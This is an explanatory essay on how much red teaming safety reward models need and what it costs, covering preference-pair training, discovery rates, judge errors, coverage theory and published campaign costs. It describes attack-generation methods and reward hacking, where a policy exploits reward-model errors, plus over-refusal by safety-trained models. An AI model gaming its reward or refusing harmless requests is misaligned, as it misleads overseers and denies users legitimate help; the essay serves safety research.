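# The cost of red teaming for safety reward models, and how many unsafe responses are needed

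## What a safety reward model is and what red teaming adds

A safety reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how safe the answer is. Chatbot developers use it to train a language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some teams reverse the scale, so that a higher number means more harm, and call the result a cost model, as Dai, Pan and colleagues do in *Safe RLHF* (2023).

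A reward model needs examples of both safe and harmful answers to learn the difference between them, but a policy with some safety training rarely gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. In red teaming, people or another language model write prompts meant to provoke the policy into harmful answers. Developers label those answers as bad and train the reward model on them. Repeating this for every new policy takes labour and computing time, so it matters how many harmful answers a developer needs and whether examples that are easier to produce would work as well.

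### From prompts to a trained policy

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a policy they have already trained to follow instructions by imitating sample answers. They sample two or more of its answers to each prompt in a set and ask a labeller which is better. Each resulting preference pair contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Developers train the reward model on many such pairs. In the last stage, the policy repeatedly answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward higher scores. Nobody has to read the answers at that stage, which makes the method affordable but also means that the reward model's mistakes can affect the policy without anyone noticing.

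*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early version of this chain, in which crowdworkers did the red teaming. They held open-ended conversations with the company's models and tried to get help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or to get toxic language. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, which was then labeled the worse of the pair.

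The workers compared two answers to a hostile prompt, and both could be harmful, even if one was less so. Bai and colleagues say this method explores bad behaviour thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A contrastive pair avoids this problem because one answer is clearly safe and the other clearly unsafe. Many later projects also replace the human labeller with a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. This makes labels cheap, but the judge's systematic errors end up in the data.

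### What one pair teaches

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. The model puts the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B at σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes, on average over all the pairs, the loss

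−log σ(R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected)).

In an invented example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed. The preferred answer refuses and the rejected answer gives instructions. If the reward model scores the refusal at 2 and the instructions at −1, the gap is 3, σ(3) is about 0.953, and the loss is about 0.05. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −3, σ(−3) is about 0.047, and the loss is about 3.05.

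The difference matters for the value of data. The force with which a pair pushes the two scores apart equals 1 − σ(gap), so it is 0.047 in the case with the right ranking and 0.953 in the case with the wrong one, about twenty times as much. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds very little. One that it gets wrong adds a lot, which is the basic argument for hunting down failures instead of labelling more of whatever comes in. (A mislabelled pair pushes just as hard, in the wrong direction.)

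The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The scores therefore have no natural threshold for "safe", and Dai and colleagues set one by training their cost model on separate safe-or-unsafe labels as well.

### Why another model's answers may not be enough

A reward model can pick up any cue that separates preferred from rejected answers in its training data. If those answers came from older models, whose harmful answers were blunt and whose refusals opened with an apology, the reward model could do well on that data by rewarding the apology. It may then score a new policy's harmful answers as safe if that policy tends to apologize first and give the harmful instructions anyway. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that answers from stronger models are easy to get, but a reward model trained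 naively on them may learn superficial features.

Two experiments outside safety suggest that the hazard is real. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained reward models on answers from the policy itself, from a weaker model or from a stronger one. Each improved on held-out answers from its own source, but those trained on other models' answers brought no improvement on the downstream tasks. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used 17 reward models to train the same policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different range of prompts, even if it scored high on the benchmark. Because the mismatch was in the base model and the prompts, this experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematical one about who should write the answers.

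Optimization makes such a misjudgement dangerous. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). Suppose the starting policy gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, β is 1, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 5 points above all the others. The answer's weight grows by a factor of about 148, and after training the policy gives it about 13% of the time. If the reward model had scored it 5 points below the others, the rate would have fallen to about 1 in 150,000. Researchers call it reward hacking, or over-optimization, when the score rises but the behaviour doesn't improve.

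Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity that true quality is spread evenly, and find that a reward model's errors do the most damage on the answers that deserve the highest scores. A reward model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly still leads to a nearly optimal policy once training has moved the policy a moderate distance from its starting point. Their analysis covers general quality. For safety, I would expect the most damaging error to be a harmful answer that the reward model rates among the best. A red team that looks only at the policy's behaviour can miss how the reward model scores such an answer.

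A reward model trained on the policy's own answers can become outdated as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained only on answers from the starting policy. If the model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits those answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's answers, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. Sampling and labelling new answers would fix this but is slow and costly, so Ackermann et al. instead reweight the old pairs to resemble the current policy's output. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without new labels, though a separate test showed that a good part of the gain came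 from a change to the penalty term.

The same failure appeared earlier in video games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply.

### Model-specific and targeted data

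In red-team data, a model-specific unsafe response is a harmful answer that the policy itself produced. The term is easily confused with targeted data, which is any example that developers select because it exposes a failure of their policy or reward model, even if the policy didn't write the answer.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a red-teaming example can be targeted without being model-specific. An attacking model writes a hostile prompt, a harmful answer and a safe answer. The policy also answers the prompt, and the system checks the policy's behaviour and the reward model's scores. Sometimes the reward model gives the attacker's harmful answer a high score, although the policy would not have written anything like it. That example is targeted but not model-specific. The system uses such examples to repair the reward model, along with examples that are both targeted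 and model-specific, in which the policy itself wrote a harmful answer and the reward model scored it highly.

In the remaining cases, the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model correctly scores it low. A red team will count these model-specific failures as successes, but they expose no error in the reward model. Liang and colleagues don't use them to repair the reward model, and instead use their prompts to train the policy. A large set of unsafe responses from the right model can therefore still contain few examples useful for repairing the reward model.

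### What "how many" can mean

A developer who asks how many examples are enough could mean attempts, unsafe responses, preference pairs or kinds of failure, and these counts can differ widely within one project. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and gets 500 unsafe responses, a discovery rate of 5%. Pairing each unsafe response with four safe responses to the same prompt gives the developer 2,000 preference pairs. If most of the 500 came from asking for harmful content inside a short story, and the rest came from a dozen other tricks, the pairs cover 13 kinds of failure.

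More attempts take more of the attackers' time or computing, and more pairs take more human labelling unless a judge model labels them. The number of kinds of failure is probably the best predictor of how the reward model will do on a new attack, but it is the hardest to count because it depends on how finely one sorts the failures.

Studies count different things, and some count more than one. Liang and colleagues report a dataset of 4,000 samples with a discovery rate of 63.5%, and compare it with a public dataset of 10,800 preference pairs. The 4,000 samples could be attempts, of which about 2,540 were failures, or they could all be failures, which would have taken about 6,300 attempts to find. Neither unit is equivalent to a preference pair, so the ratio between the datasets' sizes is only a rough guide to how much more useful a targeted example is than a public preference pair.

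### Training without a reward model

Much of the evidence on safety data comes from a different method, direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses the same kind of preference pairs but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers along the way. As Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the loss is the same Bradley–Terry loss. What changes is the score, which in DPO is

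β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π_ref(y | x) is the probability it gave before training. Lowering the loss therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with where the policy started.

An experiment with DPO shows how a set of pairs affects a policy trained directly on them. In RLHF, the pairs instead train a reward model, which has to generalize to answers that the policy has not written yet. How well it generalizes depends partly on how it is built. Razin and colleagues trained both types of scorer on the same data with six language models. The DPO type was usually less accurate on answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The first result is worrying for safety because the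 same harmful content can appear in any wording.

The amount of data may also affect DPO and reward models differently. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the number of labelled pairs, DPO did better with few and the reinforcement-learning methods did better with more. They tested summarization, not safety, but the result is reason enough not to assume that a reward model needs the same number of pairs as DPO. Even if a few hundred pairs are enough for DPO, a reward model may need more, so DPO results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

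### Two measures to read together

The common measure of a policy's safety is its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that draw a harmful answer. This rate is nearly useless as a target on its own, because a policy that refuses every request scores zero. The companion measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the policy refuses.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly to judge harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness, and vice versa. A red-team dataset in which the safe answer is nearly always a refusal can easily train the reward model to favor refusals in general.

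Liang and colleagues measured the effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. When they trained it on their full mix of data, a judge model rated 97% of the policy's answers to one set of harmful prompts as completely safe, and the policy wrongly refused 10% of the requests in an over-refusal test. When they left out the data that teaches the policy to answer harmless but alarming-looking questions, the safe share rose to 99%, but wrong refusals nearly doubled to 19%. A claim that some number of examples "improves safety" therefore needs both figures, since the safe share alone would make the second policy look better.

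Leike and colleagues raised the question of how much data a reward model needs when red teaming of language models had hardly begun. They wrote that with unlimited data from the right distribution, a large enough model could learn the correct reward function, if necessary as a lookup table. In practice, what it could learn on a realistic budget would depend on how well it generalized. They proposed, among other things, a form of adversarial training in which agents search for weaknesses in the reward model and the user reviews the failures and adds them to the training data. They compared this to the work of red teams and warned that even if it fixed the problem, it might push data requirements "beyond affordable limits".

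## What sampling arithmetic and learning theory predict

The cost of red teaming depends first on how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt exposes a failure with probability p, the discovery rate, independently of the others. The red team then needs 1/p attempts on average to find one unsafe response, and N/p to collect N of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same relation for rare behaviour in general, where an event with probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary runs of the model.

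The discovery rate that Liang and colleagues report fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after they repaired their system. Finding 1,000 unsafe responses takes about 1,575 attempts at the higher rate and about 23,300 at the lower rate, nearly 15 times as many. Chance changes these totals very little. The standard deviation for N unsafe responses at discovery rate p is √(N(1 − p))/p, or about 30 attempts at the higher rate and 720 at the lower.

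Their search stops after 4,000 failures or 15,000 attempts, which suggests that the 4,000 samples in their dataset were all failures. With the same limits and a discovery rate of 4.3%, the search would find only about 645 failures in 15,000 attempts.

The discovery rate also depends on the prompts and on how often the red team repeats them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful questions to several small models without any trick to get around their training. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the likeliest next word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. Wording mattered even more. The researchers estimated the chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading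 xenophobic attitudes at about 1 in 8 million, but one innocent rewording raised it to 28%. A red team can therefore collect many unsafe responses by repeating one effective prompt, though the responses will probably be similar.

### What the attempts cost

Let g be the cost of generating one attempt, including the policy's answer, and j the cost of having a judge model label it. A person then checks every answer that the judge flags as unsafe, at a cost of h each. The judge flags a share s of the truly unsafe answers (its sensitivity) and a share f of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). If the person is always right, N confirmed unsafe responses cost on average

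N/(p·s) · (g + j) + (N/v) · h,

where v = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f) is the share of flagged answers that are truly unsafe.

The table shows this calculation for N = 1,000, s = 96% and f = 4%. These error rates and all the prices are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts of the cost change.

| | p = 63.5% | p = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 24,225 |
| Generating, at $0.01 per attempt | $16 | $242 |
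| Judging, at $0.002 per attempt | $3 | $48 |
| Human checks, at $1 per flagged answer | $1,024 | $1,927 |
| Total | about $1,040 | about $2,220 |

The number of attempts rises almost fifteenfold, but the bill only doubles because human checking makes up most of it. If people also write the attacks, at an assumed $2 per attempt, the totals become about $4,300 and $50,400. A falling discovery rate therefore raises the cost of a human red team much more than that of an automated one. Automated searches still take longer as the rate falls. Liang and colleagues' search ran for nine hours, and at the same pace, finding as many failures at a 4.3% discovery rate would take about 133 hours.

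### Judge errors when failures are rare

With the same assumed error rates, about 98% of flagged answers are truly unsafe when p is 63.5%, but only about 52% are when p is 4.3%. Out of 1,000 attempts at 63.5%, the judge correctly flags about 610 unsafe answers and wrongly flags about 15 of the 365 safe ones. At 4.3%, it correctly flags about 41 and wrongly flags about 38, because 957 answers are now safe. If nobody checks the flags, nearly half of the "unsafe" examples at 4.3% will train the reward model to penalize harmless answers, which encourages over-refusal.

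Developers can easily miss this if they test the judge only at the start. Liang and colleagues had three security researchers review 100 answers, and the reviewers agreed with 96% of the judge's "unsafe" labels. That figure corresponds to v, not sensitivity. It came from the discovery phase, when failures were common, and may not hold once they are rare.

A low discovery rate may itself consist largely of judge errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978 that, in the notation used here, is

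true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

If the 4.3% were the share of answers that a judge flagged, and the judge's false positive rate f were 4%, the true rate would be about 0.3%. Only about 7% of the flagged answers would be unsafe, and collecting 1,000 real failures would take about 300,000 attempts instead of 23,300. With f at 1%, the true rate would be about 3.5%. The same correction barely changes the 63.5%.

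The uncorrected share is reliable only if the judge is perfect, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also shows. The correction used here is also a simplification, because it assumes a fixed false-positive rate, f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's performance can be uneven across an evaluation set. Repairing the policy could plausibly lower f if it leads to more flat refusals, which are easy to judge, or raise f if it leads to more cautious partial answers, which are hard to judge.

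Measuring f precisely enough is expensive. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 7,000 safe answers to estimate the 0.3% rate to within half a percentage point. Checking a random 200 of the flagged answers would be much cheaper and give a margin of about 0.16 points, but it would not reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

### Kinds of failure that never turn up

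A developer who has collected 1,000 failures may still have missed whole kinds of failure. If a kind makes up a share q of all failures and the collected failures are independent draws, the chance that none of n failures is of that kind is (1 − q)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/q. A developer therefore needs about 300 failures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a kind that makes up 1% of failures, and about 3,000 for a kind that makes up 0.1%. If 4.3% of attempts produce a failure, collecting that many takes about 7,000 and 70,000 attempts, respectively.

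It takes more unsafe responses to cover many rare kinds than to cover one. If 50 kinds each make up 1% of unsafe responses, a sample of 300 will miss two or three of them on average, and it takes about 690 to be 95% sure of seeing all 50.

One example of a kind of unsafe response is also far from enough for the reward model to learn that kind. A single pair shows one request in one wording, and the model may learn only a superficial cue from it. If learning a kind took 20 varied examples (an assumed number), the developer would need to find about 2,800 unsafe responses to have a 95% chance of collecting 20 examples of a kind that makes up 1% of them.

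The formula is too optimistic for an adaptive search, which uses earlier finds to guide later ones. Liang and colleagues' system builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. After a success, it multiplies the weights of the components used by up to 1.4 and also favours related ones, so the next find is more likely to resemble the last. The system caps the weight of any single component at 15% to limit this.

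In an invented example, adaptation doubles the discovery rate from 10% to 20% but cuts a rare kind of failure from 1% to 0.2% of the failures found. The red team then needs about 7,500 attempts instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the rare kind. No number of attempts will find a kind of failure that the search cannot produce. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system works with single text prompts and may cover long-context failures poorly. They also didn't design it to defend against attacks that append an optimized string of characters to the prompt.

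### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers can use the prompts they have tested to estimate the risk from a much larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt draws a certain behaviour in one sampled answer its elicitation probability. If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

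1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, they will cause one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Much of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows.

Their method assumes that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

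They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical model was too low in 72%. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text per substance, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts.

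The forecasts can give a red team modest help in deciding how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared many prompts from a cheap attacking model with fewer from an expensive one, across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts cover only the policy's failures, not how many of those failures a reward model would score as safe.

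Jones and colleagues extrapolated only to deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. But real attackers change their prompts when they see what works.

Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates of a single prompt's elicitation probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the policy's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from this altered version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original policy was to give it. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it reduces the sampling needed to estimate the probability more than the sampling needed to collect the original policy's own unsafe responses.

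*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks more promising for collecting unsafe responses because it samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts the sampling budget toward half-written answers that seem likely to end in the target failure. Liu and colleagues developed it for estimation, and whether it is useful for building training sets is still an open question. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

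### Coverage matters as well as count

Suppose the red team has its failures and has turned them into preference pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse how much a reward model can learn from n such pairs. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, and that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a cautious learner, they prove that the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most roughly

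√(d/n) × (coverage term).

The exact bound also contains constants and a term for the small chance that it fails. The coverage term is smaller when the pairs differ more often in the features that matter for the best policy's answers. If they rarely differ in those features, the error can be large even with a large dataset.

In the simplest case, each kind of harm is a separate feature, and nothing learned about one kind carries over to another. If a share q of the pairs concerns a certain kind, its coverage term is proportional to 1/√q, and the error on that kind shrinks as 1/√(nq). Only pairs about that kind reduce the error. If 1% of 10,000 pairs, or 100, concern a particular harm, halving the error on it takes 400 such pairs in total. The developer could add 30,000 pairs of the same general mix or 300 about that harm.

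This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for targeted data, and Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest comparing answers whose differences the earlier data covered poorly. But a real reward model applies some of what it learns about one kind of harm to others, so the hundredfold saving in this example is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

Poor coverage can also make a policy fail no matter how many pairs there are. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which ordinary reward-model fitting produces a policy that falls short by at least 0.1 on average for any n above 1. The cautious method lowers the scores of poorly covered answers, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They see the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough version of this caution. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025)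 later proved that a policy can do without this caution under different assumptions, but the paper's analysis of fixed datasets still uses a measure of coverage.

Coverage also changes as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this for DPO. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy's answers cover those of the ideal policy, and let ε be the error the developer will accept. If all the pairs come from the starting policy, the number needed in the worst case grows as C/ε². If each round uses a fresh batch from the updated policy, the number grows as C · ln(1/ε). For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 40,000 pairs from the starting policy or about 300 with fresh batches. If another model wrote the answers, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's in the first formula.

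The result holds for an idealized policy with exact Bradley–Terry labels and batches above a minimum size. In a related result, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO on a fixed dataset needs data that covers all the relevant answers, while reinforcement learning that samples new answers can work with partial coverage.

Fresh answers help in Kim and colleagues' analysis because each batch is more like the ideal policy's answers than the last. But as the policy becomes safer, ordinary fresh batches contain fewer of the harmful answers a red team is looking for. This doesn't matter in the analysis because the prompts always come from the same distribution. An attacker looks for prompts outside that distribution, where the policy may still give harmful answers and the reward model has been trained on few comparisons.

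Developers can't use these bounds to decide whether to collect 500 pairs or 50,000. A neural reward model has no fixed list of d features, because training changes them, and nobody knows C for harmful answers to prompts that attackers haven't invented yet. A judge model's systematic errors also violate the assumption about labels, and collecting more pairs with the same errors won't correct them.

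Even an accurate prediction of the reward model's error would leave the policy's behaviour uncertain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared ways of choosing which pairs to label, and the reward models they produced differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences. Yet the policies trained with those reward models all performed about equally well on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark for reinforcement learning from recorded data.

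## What human and automated red teaming has cost

Few organisations publish what their red teaming costs. Anthropic published costs for a crowdworker campaign in 2021 and 2022, and Liang and colleagues timed each stage of their automated search and repair in 2026. OpenAI has released some head counts and computing totals for its recent models, which indicate scale but not the cost per unsafe response.

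### Anthropic's crowdworker campaign

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports on 38,961 attacks that 324 US crowdworkers made on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Each attack was a conversation, usually one to four turns long. Anthropic hired 307 of the workers mainly for piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. It hired the other 17 through Upwork at $20 an hour.

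The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and the computing for training and running the models made the total cost at least ten times as high. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks, or roughly 13,600, as successful. Dividing the totals by these counts gives the following lower limits.

| | Crowdworkers only | With engineering and computing |
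|---|---|---|
| Total | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Per attack | $1.54 | $15.40 |
| Per attack rated successful | $4.40 | $44 |

The $1.54 is close to the $2 per human attack assumed in the earlier calculation, but the full cost is nearly eight times the assumed $2. Part of the difference is the start-up cost of building a chat interface. Anthropic would not have to build it again for a second campaign, so another 39,000 attacks would probably cost an amount between the figures in the two columns.

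Over the campaign's eight months, the attacks took at most about 3,900 hours of work in total, or about two years full-time for one person. Workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations per hour, so an attack took them six minutes or less.

The cost of a successful attack depends on who judges success. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate 1,000 of the attacks again and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.32 on the original five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. If a stricter judge had accepted only a quarter of all the attacks, the pay per success would have been $6.16 instead of $4.40. A successful conversation may also contain several harmful answers, so neither figure is the exact price of one unsafe response.

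Showing the worker two answers at every turn kept the labour cost down. If 10% of a model's answers to hostile messages are harmful, about 19% of turns will include at least one harmful answer. The worker therefore writes about half as many messages to get a harmful answer, though each message takes twice as much computing. This saves money whenever a minute of the worker's time costs more than a model's answer.

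### What the reward model got for the money

Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on a single model with 52 billion parameters. Its developers had steered it toward good behaviour with example conversations but had not yet trained it with RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues concentrated on this model because they trained their reward model on the resulting comparisons. At the Mechanical Turk rates, these attacks cost about $27,000 to $34,000.

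Bai and colleagues, who describe the policies that Anthropic trained with the red-team data, report 42,000 red-team comparisons from that kind of model. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, so they needed roughly 10,500 conversations. At the pay that Ganguli and colleagues report, each comparison cost about 38 to 48 cents. The true cost may be somewhat higher, because some conversations had fewer than four turns and Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

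A comparison cost about a tenth as much as a successful attack because every turn produces a comparison, even when the model behaves well. When both answers are harmless, the reward model learns little from the pair about what a harmful answer looks like, so the cost per useful pair can be high even when the cost per pair is low.

Light quality control also helped keep the price low. Bai and colleagues spot-checked the workers' writing instead of checking individual labels. They later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time on the combined helpfulness and red-team data, compared with 50% by chance. They had also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores.

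Almost none of this money was spent on attacking later versions of the policy. Bai and colleagues collected another 2,000 red-team comparisons from a model with an added safety filter. In the last phase, when they updated the policy roughly weekly, they collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team data. About 95% of their red-team comparisons came from a policy that had not yet been through RLHF, so the sums above are close to the cost of a single round of red teaming.

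### Attacks on safer models

Ganguli and colleagues compared four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The baseline was a plain language model prompted with one example conversation. The second was prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which made little difference to the attackers' success. The third used rejection sampling, which meant generating 16 answers at every turn and showing the attacker only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained through RLHF with the same reward model.

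Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers had the impression that these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. By the reward model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling. But the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The reward model's scores are the weaker evidence because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to raise those scores.

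These results are average ratings on a five-point scale, not shares of successful attacks, so they don't give a cost per success for each type of model. But the cost per success rises as the success rate falls. If the success rate had been 17.5% instead of 35%, the pay per success would have doubled to $8.80. At 4.3%, the discovery rate Liang and colleagues found after repairing their system, the pay per success would have been about $36, and the full cost about $360.

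The price per attack can also rise. The rejection-sampling model was slower to answer because it wrote 16 answers for every two it showed. Mechanical Turk workers weren't paid for the wait, and after they pointed this out, Bai and colleagues raised their pay for these conversations.

Harmful answers that got through rejection sampling were probably worth the extra money to a developer repairing a reward model. Such an answer reached the worker either because the reward model had scored it too highly or because nearly all 16 answers were harmful. In the first case, the attack exposed an error in the reward model, which an attack on an unfiltered policy does not do. Yet Bai and colleagues had only 2,000 red-team comparisons from models that used rejection sampling.

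The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made 80% of them, or more than 600 each on average. Workers were paid per set, which rewarded speed, and some reused one sentence, changing only a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The dataset also lacks a successful class of role-play attacks that Anthropic's own staff found. For a developer who needs examples of many kinds of failure, another variation on the same sentence is worth much less than the $1.54 it cost.

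Hourly pay reduces workers' incentive to repeat themselves. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get high-quality conversations through Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. At $20 an hour, a six-minute attack would cost $2, about a third more than the lowest piece rate. It would cost more if workers took more care over each conversation.

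### Experts in recent campaigns

OpenAI's recent documents describe work by specialists, whose time costs more than a crowdworker's. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. The experts' work was broader than red teaming, and its cost is hard to estimate from the head count alone, because the total would be about 1,400 hours if each expert gave one day and about 27,000 if each gave a month.

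A head count may not be a count of red-teamers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners who gave feedback on real uses of the model. It lists the targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology separately, so dividing a budget by 200 would not give the cost per red-teamer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies in June 2026 and said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its defences, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) reported. Outside specialists at SecureBio also ran a test with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones correctly, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

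At that rate, a tester would need about three high-risk prompts on average to find one that the model doesn't refuse. Running three prompts costs almost nothing. Writing prompts that are truly high-risk is expensive, and so is deciding whether an answer contains anything dangerous, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless reply. The specialists can reuse their prompts, though, so the cost of the prompts per model falls with each model they test.

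### The running time of an automated search

Liang and colleagues completed their procedure in about 13 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The search for failures took 9 hours (69% of the total), training the reward model took 2.5, and training the policy took 1.5. The time for the policy covers one pass through its training data, although the paper's list of settings gives two. A second pass at the same speed would raise the total to 14.5 hours and lower the search's share to 62%.

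Nine hours on eight processors is 72 processor-hours, or 0.018 processor-hours for each of the 4,000 samples. This is an upper limit, because some processors may have been idle for part of the search.

A separate timing in the same paper supports the earlier reading that the 4,000 samples are successful prompts, not attempts. The system took 6.75 hours to collect 3,000 successful prompts, three-quarters of the nine hours it took to collect the 4,000 samples. If the 4,000 had been attempts, the reported discovery rate of 63.5% would have yielded only 2,540 successes, and 3,000 would have taken about 10.6 hours. At that rate, finding 4,000 successful prompts required about 6,300 attempts, each taking about five seconds and at most 0.011 processor-hours.

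Some of these failures are errors of the reward model alone, with no unsafe response from the policy. If a quarter of the 4,000 failures were of this kind (a hypothetical share), finding each unsafe response would have taken 0.024 processor-hours instead of 0.018.

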